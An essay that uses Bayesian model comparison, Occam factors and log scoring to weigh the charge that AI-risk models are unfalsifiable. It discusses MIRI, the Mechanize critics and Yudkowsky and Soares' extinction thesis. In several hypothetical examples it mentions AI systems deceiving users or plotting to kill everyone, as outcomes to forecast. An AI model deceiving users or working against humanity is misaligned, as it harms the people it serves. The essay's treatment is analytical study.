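# Vague models of AI risk and the Bayesian penalty for spread-out predictions

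## The charge that AI risk models predict nothing

People who study and build artificial intelligence disagree about whether systems much more capable than humans would lead to catastrophe, including human extinction. Pessimists think advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe unless governments stop it or researchers come to understand it much better. Optimists think it probably will not. Each camp contains many models. A model, or hypothesis, is a view of how AI will develop that assigns probabilities to what people will observe, or would if someone worked them out.

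A recurring complaint in this dispute is that the pessimists' models fit whatever happens, so nobody can confirm or refute them before it is too late to matter. Some pessimists say the same of the optimists. Bayesian statistics treats probabilities as degrees of belief and has an exact rule for revising them, so we can use it to calculate how much this kind of fault in a model should lower our confidence in it.

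### Who makes the charge, and against whom

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, has warned of extinction from AI for longer than almost anyone. On 29 May 2024, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy to accompany its shift from technical alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend) towards policy. MIRI wrote that its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would prevent disaster.

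Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who put the chance of extinction this century below 20%, replied publicly that the institute's researchers rarely make new predictions about what will happen before the disaster, which makes their theories look unfalsifiable. He also found their arguments hard to pin down because they rely so much on analogy and metaphor. As a test, he proposed that anyone whose model supports sweeping claims at high confidence should be able to use the same model to make forecasts about the nearer future that other people could check.

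Eighteen months later Barnett made the case at length with his co-founders at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI and that critics say will help destroy the world. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that AIs built with anything like present training methods will acquire alien preferences and, once they are stronger than humans, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

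The three critics want a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives to have some testable consequence for existing AIs. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a real hostile superintelligence as proof, but they call a theory with consequences only for future superintelligences "functionally unfalsifiable". They say Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their view had been compatible with both all along. The critics call the result "an unfalsifiable theory that only ever explains data after the fact".

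The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen draws the stronger conclusion that the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence is unfounded. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public arguments about AI risk into numbered premises, reconstructs his reasoning as roughly that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. A critic made a more careful version of the argument in the discussion under a forum post, *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, saying that if someone's causal understanding of intelligence is tight enough to give a 99% chance of doom, it should also give some tight predictions about what happens before then.

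Yudkowsky can hardly object to this standard, because he argued for it in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*. He told readers to ask what a belief does not allow to happen, and wrote that a belief that rules nothing out "floats".

Optimists face the counter-charge that they too rarely say what would count against their view. In the same forum discussion, a defender of the pessimists replied that claims that AI will not cause doom have no predictive content either, and that pessimists had at least written down arguments that others could attack. The defender also listed some old forecasts, including one that companies would race to build general AI and sacrifice safety along the way.

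The Mechanize essay itself gives the counter-charge some support. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep making AI safer the way engineers made cars and planes safer, by releasing versions, noticing problems and fixing them. They name no finding that would show this expectation is wrong. They come closest when they concede that an instantaneous jump from weak AI to all-powerful AI would break their argument.

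People who sell AI face the same complaint. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Russell’s Teapot* criticizes the chief executives of AI companies for "a deluge of unfalsifiable predictions" that range from mass unemployment to human extinction. This doesn't clear the pessimists, since both camps can have models that predict nothing. Whether they are equally at fault is a separate question.

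### Bayes' rule in odds form

Working out what the fault costs takes a few terms. The prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence. The likelihood is the probability the hypothesis gives to that evidence. Odds are the ratio between the probabilities of two rival hypotheses, so 20% against 80% makes odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule then says how evidence $E$ changes the odds between hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$:

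$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

The fraction on the left is the new odds, the next is the prior odds, and the last is the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the two likelihoods. If a hypothesis leaves something open, its likelihood has to be an average over the possibilities, and this averaging produces the penalty for vagueness. It is convenient to count evidence in bits, where one bit is a Bayes factor of 2, two bits is 4, and ten bits is about 1,000.

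Suppose $H_1$ starts at 20% and $H_2$ at 80%, and then something happens that had a probability of 60% under $H_1$ and 15% under $H_2$.

- Bayes factor: 0.60 / 0.15 = 4, or two bits in favour of $H_1$.
- New odds: 1/4 × 4 = 1, so each hypothesis now stands at 50%.

The calculation always needs a rival. A model that gave only 10% to what happened still gains on one that gave it 1%.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. A Bayesian asks how much each observation raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis relative to its rivals. This test suits hypotheses that predict probabilities, which seldom rule out any observation completely but can still lose nearly all their support a few bits at a time.

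The AI risk figures that get the most press are for "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. In *Not Even Wrong*, the Cosmos Institute asked what outcome would show that a P(doom) of 30% was wrong, and concluded that such figures have no empirical content.

The outcome would be evidence about the 30% estimate, even though it couldn't refute it. Compare it with a rival estimate of 1% for the same date. If the date passes without a catastrophe, the Bayes factor is 0.99/0.70, or about 1.4, which is half a bit of evidence for the 1% estimate. If the catastrophe happens, the evidence is much stronger, with a factor of 30, or almost five bits, in favor of the 30% estimate, although there may be nobody left to calculate it.

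The Cosmos Institute makes a stronger point when it objects that these figures have no set date for scoring them, and that forecasters have no comparable events on which to test their judgement. A P(doom) estimate alone can't be tested in the meantime, so anyone who offers one also has to make predictions about nearer events. The essay suggests suitable ones, such as which training methods will produce deceptive behaviour.

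### Three complaints in one phrase

"It predicts nothing" can mean that a model spreads its probability widely over possible outcomes, that it gives the same probabilities as its rival, or that nobody has made it definite enough to give any probabilities. People switch between these meanings, which have quite different consequences.

A made-up case shows how. Suppose the question is whether, over the next two years, testers will catch new AI systems deceiving users less often than now, about as often, or more often. Four risk models are compared. The first is sharp, meaning that it puts most of its probability on few outcomes, and here it favours a fall. The second is diffuse and spreads its probability evenly. The third gives the same probabilities as the sharp model on this question, though the two may differ about what happens in thirty years. The fourth is purely verbal: "AI will behave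 in ways its developers did not expect." Over the two years, the rate falls.

| Model | Less often | About as often | More often | Bayes factor for the sharp model over this one, after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 80% | 10% | 10% | – |
| Diffuse | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.4 (1.3 bits) |
| Twin | 80% | 10% | 10% | 1 (0 bits) |
| Verbal | none | none | none | cannot be calculated |

The evidence favors the sharp model over the diffuse one by a factor of 2.4, because the diffuse model gave two-thirds of its probability to outcomes that did not happen. This disadvantage is the Occam penalty, and it applies only when the sharp model's prediction succeeds. If deception had become more common, the evidence would have favored the diffuse model by a factor of 3.3. So a critic who objects that a pessimist's theory allows for anything also needs to show that a rival theory allowed for less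 and turned out right.

The theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes vague predictions about some things and definite predictions about others. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict" and, in the same sentence, "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

The twin is as sharp as the sharp model and made the same successful forecast, so the odds between the two do not change. They would not have changed if the rate had risen, either. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office, which could be generosity or a plot to poison everyone. The cookies look the same in both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about what it wants, because developers trained it to sound friendly.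 The critics answer that the sinister reading stays implausible without specific evidence for it.

In Bayesian terms, that answer is about the prior. It is obviously right about cookies, since everyone has long experience with coworkers and almost none of them are poisoners, but the prior for superintelligence is what people disagree about.

This also limits what Andreessen can conclude from the charge. If a risk model and its rival have made the same predictions about everything observed so far, the evidence has not favored either one, and calling the risk model unfounded requires a separate argument about how plausible it was to begin with. The charge is a bigger problem for a pessimist who claims to have reached 99% confidence by watching AI develop. If both models made the same predictions about those developments, watching them cannot have changed the odds, and the pessimist's confidence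 must come from the prior and from theoretical argument.

The verbal model has no numbers because its one sentence is compatible with all three results and assigns no probability to any of them. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) noticed that confident people in general avoid claims that somebody could refute. Some say that AIs can never reason, but not that an AI will never beat a human at Go. Others say that AIs will be as smart as PhDs, but not that one will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley. As a remedy, Carlini offered a questionnaire of about 30 items. For half of them, respondents give the probability of a yes-or-no event, and for the other half, they give a range that they are 90% sure will contain the answer. They can also sign up for a yearly email, up to 2030, on how their answers have held up.

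Until someone does this kind of work on a verbal model, nobody can score it. The odds stay where they were, as they do with the twin, but with the twin one knows that the evidence is neutral, and here one knows nothing about which way it points. The numbers also have to come from someone who does not yet know the result. A theorist who waits for deception to fall and then announces that the theory gave this 80% has not supplied a likelihood. (Much of the quarrel over whether particular AI incidents support the pessimists comes down to this step.)

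Barnett and colleagues conflate two of these situations, which should be scored differently. They write that either Yudkowsky and Soares are reinterpreting their past claims or the claims were always vague enough to fit any observation, and that the result is the same. If the old claims implied that friendly language models were unlikely, the theory made a prediction that failed, and it lost support that later reinterpretation can't restore. If the old claims implied nothing either way, the theory neither lost nor gained support on that account.

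The essay leans towards the first reading in places. It observes that people rarely if ever catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and says that such plotting is what the theory "would most naturally predict". If so, the theory is falsifiable after all, and the evidence so far counts against it.

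## How averaging over possibilities penalises a spread-out hypothesis

Most views about AI leave some details open. Someone might expect more capable AI systems to deceive their users more often, but have only a rough idea how much more often. This view's likelihood is the average probability of what testers observed across all the rates of increase the view allows, with more weight given to rates that seemed more plausible before the tests. Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood, or the evidence.

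Write $H$ for the hypothesis, $D$ for the data and $\theta$ for whatever the hypothesis leaves open. Then

$$P(D\mid H)=\int P(D\mid \theta,H)\,p(\theta\mid H)\,d\theta$$

Inside the integral, $P(D\mid\theta,H)$ is the likelihood of the data if the unknown quantity has the value $\theta$. The prior, $p(\theta\mid H)$, measures how plausible that value was under the hypothesis before the data came in. If $\theta$ can take only discrete values, the integral is a weighted sum.

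The physicist David MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, works through an example small enough to do by counting, the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One hypothesis is that each number is the previous one plus a fixed whole number. Another is that each number comes from the previous one, $x$, by a rule of the form $cx^3+dx^2+e$, where $c$, $d$ and $e$ are fractions. Both can reproduce the four numbers exactly, so fit alone can't separate them. Adding 4 works, and so does the cubic rule with $c = -1/11$, $d = 9/11$ and $e = 23/11$, which predicts −19.9 as the next number.

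Suppose that under the adding hypothesis the first number and the step could each be any whole number from −50 to 50. That makes 101 × 101 combinations, only one of which gives this sequence, so the marginal likelihood is 1/10,201, or about 0.0001. For the cubic rule, MacKay keeps the same range for the first number and lets each fraction have any numerator from −50 to 50 over any denominator from 1 to 50. That makes about 13 trillion combinations, of which 32 give the sequence because each fraction can be written in several ways (−1/11 is also −2/22). The marginal likelihood is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The Bayes factor is therefore about forty million, or 25 bits, in favour of adding, even though MacKay treats the two hypotheses as equally plausible at the start.

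### Breadth against height

The cubic hypothesis loses because it could have produced so many other sequences. The probabilities a hypothesis gives to all possible data sets must add up to 1, so more probability for one means less for others. MacKay illustrated this with a figure whose horizontal axis lists every possible data set. The height of a hypothesis's curve is its marginal likelihood for each data set, and every curve has the same area under it. A sharp hypothesis has a tall, narrow curve and a diffuse one has a low, wide curve, so the sharp hypothesis has a higher marginal likelihood within its narrow region and a lower one almost everywhere else.

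MacKay's figure was a sketch, but Murray and Ghahramani (2005) computed a real one in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*. They took nine points in a square grid and gave each point one of two labels, which allows 512 patterns. Three of their models assumed a roughly straight boundary between the labels and had one, two or three adjustable weights for placing it. A fourth gave every pattern the same probability, 1/512. The boundary models did better than the fourth on patterns that a straight line could roughly divide, but worse on a pattern that no line could divide well.

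That winner had no adjustable weights, which is a problem for measuring complexity by counting them. Murray and Ghahramani point out that another model with no weights could give a probability of 1/8 to each of eight patterns and zero to the rest. If one of those eight turned up, this model would beat the earlier one, which gives every pattern the same probability, by a factor of 64. Neither model has adjustable weights, so the six-bit difference comes entirely from how widely each spreads its predictions.

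They also found that a hypothesis can be vague about its own workings and still make sharp predictions. Their boundary models allowed a very wide range of weights, but most of those weights produced a clean boundary, so the predictions were fairly definite. The same could hold for a theory of AI motives. A pessimist who does not know which goals an AI will acquire incurs no penalty if nearly all the goals the theory allows would lead to the same observable behaviour. If different goals would lead to different behaviour, uncertainty about the goals spreads out the predictions, and the theory is penalised.

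### The Occam factor

MacKay also derived a simple approximation for the size of the penalty. Suppose the hypothesis leaves one quantity, $w$, open and initially treats all values in a range of width $\sigma_w$ as equally plausible. The prior density is then $1/\sigma_w$ throughout that range. Only values close to the best-fitting one, $\hat w$, make the observed data likely, and these span a range of width $\sigma_{w|D}$.

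The marginal likelihood is the area under the curve of likelihood times prior. That curve has a single peak at $\hat w$, so its area is roughly the height of the peak times its width:

$$P(D\mid H)\;\approx\;P(D\mid \hat w,H)\times\frac{1}{\sigma_w}\times\sigma_{w|D}\;=\;\underbrace{P(D\mid \hat w,H)}_{\text{best-fit likelihood}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\sigma_{w|D}}{\sigma_w}}_{\text{Occam factor}}$$

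The best-fit likelihood is the most favourable figure for the hypothesis, because it uses the value of $w$ that best fits the data. Multiplying it by the Occam factor, the fraction of the original range of $w$ that remains plausible given the data, reduces it. The factor is named after Occam's razor, the maxim (after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham) that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits.

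Suppose a view allowed a yearly growth rate anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the data then narrow it to a band 5 points wide. The Occam factor is 1/20, so a rival that fits equally well and predicted that band in advance gains 4.3 bits over the open-ended view. MacKay suggests thinking of the open-ended view as a collection of separate, definite hypotheses. Here there are 20, and the data rule out all but one.

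When a hypothesis leaves several independent quantities open, the penalties for each multiply. MacKay illustrates this with a picture of a tree with what looks like a box behind it, sticking out on both sides of the trunk. If there are two boxes, they happen to have the same height (1 chance in 20, on MacKay's rough assumptions) and the same colour (1 in 16), and each happens to have an edge hidden by the tree or the other box (1 in 2 for each). These coincidences make the picture more than 1,000 times less probable if there are two boxes than if there is one.

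The approximation needs a single, well-behaved peak, and Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*, warn that it can do badly for modern models with enormous numbers of parameters. They give a version that holds for any shape. With $\hat\theta$ as the most probable value after seeing the data,

$$\log P(D\mid H)=\log P(D\mid\hat\theta,H)-\log\frac{p(\hat\theta\mid D,H)}{p(\hat\theta\mid H)}$$

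The last term compares the probability of $\hat\theta$ under the hypothesis after the data are taken into account with its probability before. The larger the rise, the more the hypothesis had to be adjusted to fit the data, and the more support it loses.

### Mercury and the adjustable theory

Since the 1840s astronomers had known that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves forward about 43 arc-seconds a century more than Newton's theory of gravity could explain. (An arc-second is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Proposed explanations included an undiscovered planet called Vulcan, rings of matter around the Sun, a slightly flattened Sun, and an exponent in Newton's law that was not exactly 2. Each had a quantity that its supporters could adjust to match the observed shift. Einstein's general theory of relativity, announced in 1915, had no such quantity, and it implied a shift of 42.9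 arc-seconds, by the figure in use at the time.

The astronomer William Jefferys and the statistician James Berger quantified this in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (1992). They took their measurement from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who rejected relativity and still believed in the rings. Poor gave the unexplained shift as 41.6 arc-seconds, with an error that Jefferys and Berger converted to a standard deviation of 2.0.

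If relativity is right, measurements should scatter around 42.9 in a bell curve with that standard deviation. A measurement can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, so the calculation uses probability densities, meaning probability per arc-second, and the ratio of two densities serves as the Bayes factor. For relativity the density at the observed value is

$$\frac{1}{2.0\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left[-\frac12\left(\frac{41.6-42.9}{2.0}\right)^2\right]\approx 0.16$$

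The adjustable Newtonian theory is harder, because somebody has to decide what it predicted before the measurement. Jefferys and Berger reasoned that Newton's theory worked very well elsewhere, so small departures from it were more believable than large ones, in either direction. That suggested a bell curve around zero. A shift of as much as 100 arc-seconds would have disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice, so they gave the curve a standard deviation of 50, a rough judgement that turned out not to decide the result. Measurement error widens it very slightly, to $\sqrt{50^2+2^2}=50.04$. The density at the observed value is then

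$$\frac{1}{50.04\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left[-\frac12\left(\frac{41.6}{50.04}\right)^2\right]\approx 0.0056$$

Before rounding, the ratio of the two densities is 28.6, so Poor's own measurement supports relativity over the theory he preferred by almost five bits.

With its shift set to exactly 41.6, the adjustable theory fits better than relativity, with a density of 0.199 against 0.161, a ratio of about 1.24. But the comparison uses the theory's average density over all the shifts it allowed, which is 1/35 of the density at its best fit. Most of this reduction comes from the widths, since 2/50 is 1/25. The rest arises because 41.6 is some way from zero, where the theory had put most of its weight. Dividing 35 by 1.24 gives the 28.6 again, apart from rounding.

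### When the sharp theory misses

The result depends on Mercury having done what relativity said. Keep both theories as they are and move the measurement:

| Measured shift (arc-seconds) | Density, relativity | Density, adjustable theory | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.9 | 0.199 | 0.0055 | 36 for relativity |
| 41.6 (actual) | 0.161 | 0.0056 | 28.6 for relativity |
| 37.6 | 0.0060 | 0.0060 | about 1 |
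| 35.0 | 0.00008 | 0.0062 | 76 for the adjustable theory |
| 30.0 | 0.0000000002 | 0.0067 | 36 million for the adjustable theory |

The measurement favours relativity if it falls between about 37.6 and 48.3, and otherwise it favours the adjustable theory. The probability of a measurement in that interval was 99% under relativity and about 6% under the adjustable theory.

Relativity also stood to lose far more than it could gain. A perfect match would have raised its odds against the adjustable theory by a factor of only 36, because that theory had also given some probability to that region. A miss by 13 arc-seconds would have lowered those odds by a factor of 36 million. Jefferys and Berger's simplest example has the same asymmetry. A friend known for pranks tosses a coin that either has two heads or is fair. Five heads in a row favour the two-headed coin by 32 to 1, but a single tail rules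 it out.

The more outcomes a hypothesis spreads its probability over, the more a sharper rival can gain when its prediction comes true. Compilers of mathematical tables used to round figures ending in 5 up or down at random, so that the pattern would expose anyone who copied them. A table of a thousand sines might have about 100 such figures. A competitor's table would certainly have the same pattern if it was copied, but would have it with probability $2^{-100}$ if it was compiled independently, so a match is 100 bits of evidence for copying. Jefferys and Berger say that the hypothesis of independent work "hedges its bets", while the hypothesis of copying puts all its probability on one outcome.

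Forecasters rarely gain anything like 100 bits from a prediction about AI. If a forecaster correctly places a measured rate in a narrow range, and a rival spread its probability evenly over a range ten times as wide, the forecaster gains 3.3 bits over the rival. Such gains are worthwhile, but an optimist or pessimist who collects a few of them with narrow, confident forecasts can lose them all if the next forecast is wrong.

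### Improbable stories that predict sharply

Another way to penalise a complex hypothesis is to give it a low prior. As Fowlie (2026) recounts in *It's all in your head*, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921 that scientists should give simpler laws higher prior probability. Fowlie calls this a manual razor, because somebody has to apply it. The Occam factor penalises complexity without anyone deciding to favour simpler hypotheses, and Adrian Smith and David Spiegelhalter described it in 1980 as "fully automatic".

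The manual razor, a deliberate preference for simpler hypotheses, enters Bayes' rule through the prior odds, and the Occam factor enters through the Bayes factor. To separate the two, MacKay gives both hypotheses equal priors in his examples. This shows that the results favouring adding 4 and a single box don't depend on a prior preference for simplicity.

A prior that favours simplicity needs a way to measure it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. Fortuin (2026) argued in a workshop talk that no practical definition of simplicity works universally, because it always depends on a prior belief or a way of representing the problem. The Occam factor avoids part of this difficulty because it does not require ranking hypotheses by elegance, though it still requires specifying what each one predicted.

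For catastrophe scenarios, the two ways of penalising complexity can have opposite effects. Suppose a scenario needs seven things to happen in turn, and each has an even chance given the ones before it. The scenario's prior probability is then 1/128, or about 0.8%, and every added detail lowers it. But details also make predictions more definite. For example, testers might have a 90% chance of finding a particular warning sign within a year if the scenario were true, and a 5% chance if it were false.

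- If they find the sign, the Bayes factor is 0.90/0.05 = 18, and the scenario rises from 0.8% to about 12%.
- If they don't, the factor is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, and it falls below 0.1%.

The prior already accounts for the scenario's complexity, which made it improbable from the start. Marking it down again for being complicated, after it yielded a sharp and correct prediction, would penalise it twice for the same fault. "AI will end badly somehow" has a much higher prior than any particular story because it includes all of them, but it gives little basis for predicting what testers will find next year.

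It is usually fair to call an elaborate scenario far-fetched, which is an objection to its prior. The criticism that it could fit any result is an objection to its likelihoods, and is fair only if the added details concern things nobody will be able to observe, such as what a system does after it has taken over.

### Large models and future accuracy

Some statisticians distrust rewarding models for simplicity. Fowlie cites Andrew Gelman, who doubts that social scientists should favour models that leave factors out for simplicity's sake. Gelman raised this with MacKay, who agreed that people should use models as large as they believe the problem requires, and that it is a mistake to bias a model towards simplicity for some arbitrary reason. MacKay's claim about Occam factors was only that averaging honestly over such a model applies Occam's razor automatically, whether or not the modeller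 wants it. Gelman accepted this for continuous features, such as how wiggly a curve should be. He still disliked using the calculation to conclude that some effect has, say, a 60% probability of being exactly zero, when one could keep the effect in the model and shrink its estimated size.

Rasmussen and Ghahramani, in *Occam's Razor*, had already shown how a very large model can avoid the penalty. They fitted sums of waves to 24 noisy points, varying the number of frequencies. When the prior allowed waves of every frequency to be equally large, the marginal likelihood peaked at about six frequencies and then fell. When the prior kept the high-frequency waves small, adding frequencies beyond a certain number made no difference to the marginal likelihood, because the extra waves hardly changed the range of curves the model predicted. The penalty reappeared when they compared different priors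 for a model with 200 frequencies. Priors that allowed much more erratic curves than the data supported did worse.

Including chip supply, company politics and the psychology of regulators makes a model of AI development larger, but the model loses support only if these additions spread its predictions over outcomes that do not occur.

Gelman's remaining doubt applies to disputes between pessimists and optimists, because these usually involve a few separate models, none of which is likely to be exactly right. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), Gelman reported that for separate models, other ways of combining predictions seem to work much better than weighting each model by its Bayesian probability. One is stacking, which chooses the weights by how well the combined model predicts data not used to fit the models. Bayes factors between whole worldviews therefore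 deserve some caution, even when the arithmetic is right.

A more technical objection comes from machine learning. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under the hypothesis before it was updated on them, whereas people often want to know how well the updated hypothesis will predict new data. A hypothesis can start out very diffuse and forecast well after updating on a little data, but its poor early predictions still lower its marginal likelihood.

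For example, after the 1921 measurement, anyone using the adjustable theory of Mercury's orbit would have put the shift near 41.5, give or take 2. Suppose a second measurement of the same quality had come out at 43.0. It would have favoured relativity over the updated theory by only about 1.6 to 1, compared with 28.6 to 1 for the first measurement. Someone who only wanted to predict Mercury's position could have used either theory.

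Lotfi and colleagues therefore suggest a conditional marginal likelihood, which scores a model only on the later data, given what it learned from the early data. They also describe how the ordinary marginal likelihood can favour the wrong model. A model built around the very data set used to score it gets a very high marginal likelihood, because it puts nearly all its probability on what happened, but it may predict new data very badly. The same problem arises when a theorist supplies likelihoods after learning the result, and nothing in the calculation shows that this was done.

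None of this counts against Jefferys and Berger's use of the method. Lotfi and colleagues themselves cite Mercury as a good use of the marginal likelihood, since the question there was which of several fixed hypotheses the data supported. Whether the theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was right about what training does to an AI is the same kind of question, so the theory's early vagueness should count against it. Whose forecasts to rely on for the next two years is a different question, because a camp that started out vague and has since learned from events could forecast well.

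Later writers have not settled how far the two questions differ. Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, replied that the various measures agree with enough data, but can disagree badly with little data, sometimes ranking models in opposite orders. Kirsch's simple regression example shows that the conditional version can also pick the worse forecaster. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defends the original measure, arguing that a high marginal likelihood gives mathematical guarantees about performance on new data if the Bayesian calculation is correct, but calls the debate "far from concluded". *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026) repeats the worry that the prior determines which kind of complexity the marginal likelihood penalises, and that this may not be the kind that matters for the task.

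Kirsch's point about small amounts of data is the most troubling one for AI risk, because the two camps have given numbers on few of the same questions. Lotfi and colleagues also use "new data" to mean fresh examples from the same source as the old ones, whereas many pessimists expect AI systems stronger than humans to behave differently from those tested so far.

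## Adding up log scores across a series of predictions

Evidence about AI arrives as a series of results, perhaps a set of test scores in spring and an incident report in autumn. To judge a hypothesis on the whole series, one needs the probability it gave to all the results together. The chain rule of probability builds this up from predictions made one at a time:

$$P(D_1,\dots,D_n\mid H)=P(D_1\mid H)\times P(D_2\mid D_1,H)\times\cdots\times P(D_n\mid D_1,\dots,D_{n-1},H)$$

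Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(D_1,\dots,D_n\mid H)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(D_i\mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1},H)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. Each term on the right is a log score, the logarithm of the probability the hypothesis assigned to one result given all the earlier results. Base-2 logarithms give scores in bits. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome a 50% probability scores −1, one who gave it 25% scores −2, and one who gave it 100% scores 0, the best possible score on a yes-or-no question.

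The two measurements of Mercury's orbit, one real and one imagined, give Bayes factors of 28.6 and 1.6 in favor of relativity, or 4.8 and 0.7 bits. These add up to 5.5 bits, the same as a single comparison using both measurements. Nearly all of the Occam penalty falls on the first prediction.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit I. J. Good with pointing out in 1952 that the log of a Bayes factor, which he called the weight of evidence, is the difference between two log scores. They add that Bayes factors can therefore compare any forecasting rules, as well as formal statistical models. Philip Dawid gave the step-by-step version in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). He named the approach "prequential", short for "predictive sequential" (see the tutorial *Prequential Analysis*).

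The identity also works in reverse. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), any strategy for giving probabilities to the next outcome defines a probability distribution over whole sequences. This is useful for forecasts about AI, because few pessimists or optimists have a model with a written-down prior to average over. Someone who states a probability before each result still has a marginal likelihood for the series, even if the probabilities come from a mixture of theory and hunch.

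The conditional marginal likelihood scores a model only on later data, so it drops the first few terms of the chain-rule sum. *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* (2026) notes that these terms depend most on the prior. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, suggest setting aside perhaps 10% or 50% of the data for training and judging models on the rest. Researchers can still report the score on the training data separately to assess the prior. Rival AI forecasters could publish both totals, provided they agree on where to split the data before they see the scores.

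### Why the logarithm

Yudkowsky argued for logarithmic scoring in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, using the example of a light that flashes red 50% of the time, blue 30% and green 20%. If a forecaster's score is the probability given to the colour that comes up, honest forecasts average 0.38 but putting 100% on red averages 0.50, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best on average by stating the probabilities they believe. The logarithmic score is proper, and so is the Brier score, which is based on squared errors.

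To choose between them, Yudkowsky added a requirement: two flashes must earn the same total whether the scorer treats them as two predictions or as one. Suppose a forecaster gives green 60% on the first flash and, after seeing green, gives blue 25% on the second. The probability for green followed by blue was then 15%, so the requirement is

$$\text{Score}(0.15)=\text{Score}(0.60)+\text{Score}(0.25)$$

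Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and no other reasonably smooth function does. In bits, the two scores are −0.74 and −2.00, so the score for the pair is −2.74.

The argument assumes that a score depends only on the probability given to what happened. Without that assumption, additivity is less distinctive. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, show that any proper score can be added up along a series and the total will still reward honesty. The log score has the further property that its total matches the score for the joint forecast.

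McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* gives an example in which the Brier score fails this test. One forecaster gives a 1/2 chance of rain in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo. Another gives 1/3 for New York and 4/5 for Tokyo. Both forecasters treat rain in the two cities as independent, and it rains in both.

| Method (lower is better) | Forecaster with 1/2 and 1/2 | Forecaster with 1/3 and 4/5 |
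|---|---|---|
| Brier, one city at a time | 0.500 | 0.484 |
| Brier, four joint outcomes | 0.750 | 0.844 |
| Bits lost, either way | 2.00 | 1.91 |

Combining the questions changes the winner under the Brier score but not under the log score. Fong and Holmes proved more generally that, when the order of the data carries no information, the logarithm is the only score of its kind that gives a Bayesian model the same total however one orders or groups the data.

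The log score's main drawback is that it penalizes confident errors very heavily. Gneiting and Raftery tested several scores on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. The typical error was about 1.55 times what the spread of the forecasts implied, but the log score was best when they widened the spread by a factor of 2.41, because a few forecasts had been far too narrow. Another proper score, which is less sensitive to extreme cases, was best at a factor of 1.62.

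A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens loses infinitely many bits. McCutcheon thinks this is deserved, and notes that a forecaster who gives it even a one-in-a-trillion chance loses only about 40 bits. Still, an AI forecaster who puts 99.9% on the wrong answer loses about ten bits on one question. Anyone publishing a total should therefore also list the score for each question, so readers can see whether a single miss decided the result.

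### Ten yes-or-no questions

Suppose two people forecast ten unrelated yes-or-no questions about AI over the coming year. The first picks the more likely answer to each question and gives it 90%. The second gives each answer 50%.

Each time the first forecaster's answer is right, that forecaster gains $\log_2(0.9/0.5)=0.85$ bits on the second. Each wrong answer loses $\log_2(0.5/0.1)=2.32$ bits.

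| Answers right | Total at 90% | Total at 50% | Lead of the 90% forecaster | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.5 | −10 | 8.5 bits | 357 for the 90% forecaster |
| 9 | −4.7 | −10 | 5.3 bits | 40 for the 90% forecaster |
| 8 | −7.9 | −10 | 2.1 bits | 4.4 for the 90% forecaster |
| 7 | −11.0 | −10 | −1.0 bits | 2 for the 50% forecaster |
| 6 | −14.2 | −10 | −4.2 bits | 18 for the 50% forecaster |

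The 50% forecaster gives a probability of 1/1,024 to each of the 1,024 possible patterns of answers. The 90% forecaster gives 35% to a single pattern and much of the rest to patterns that differ from it in only a few answers.

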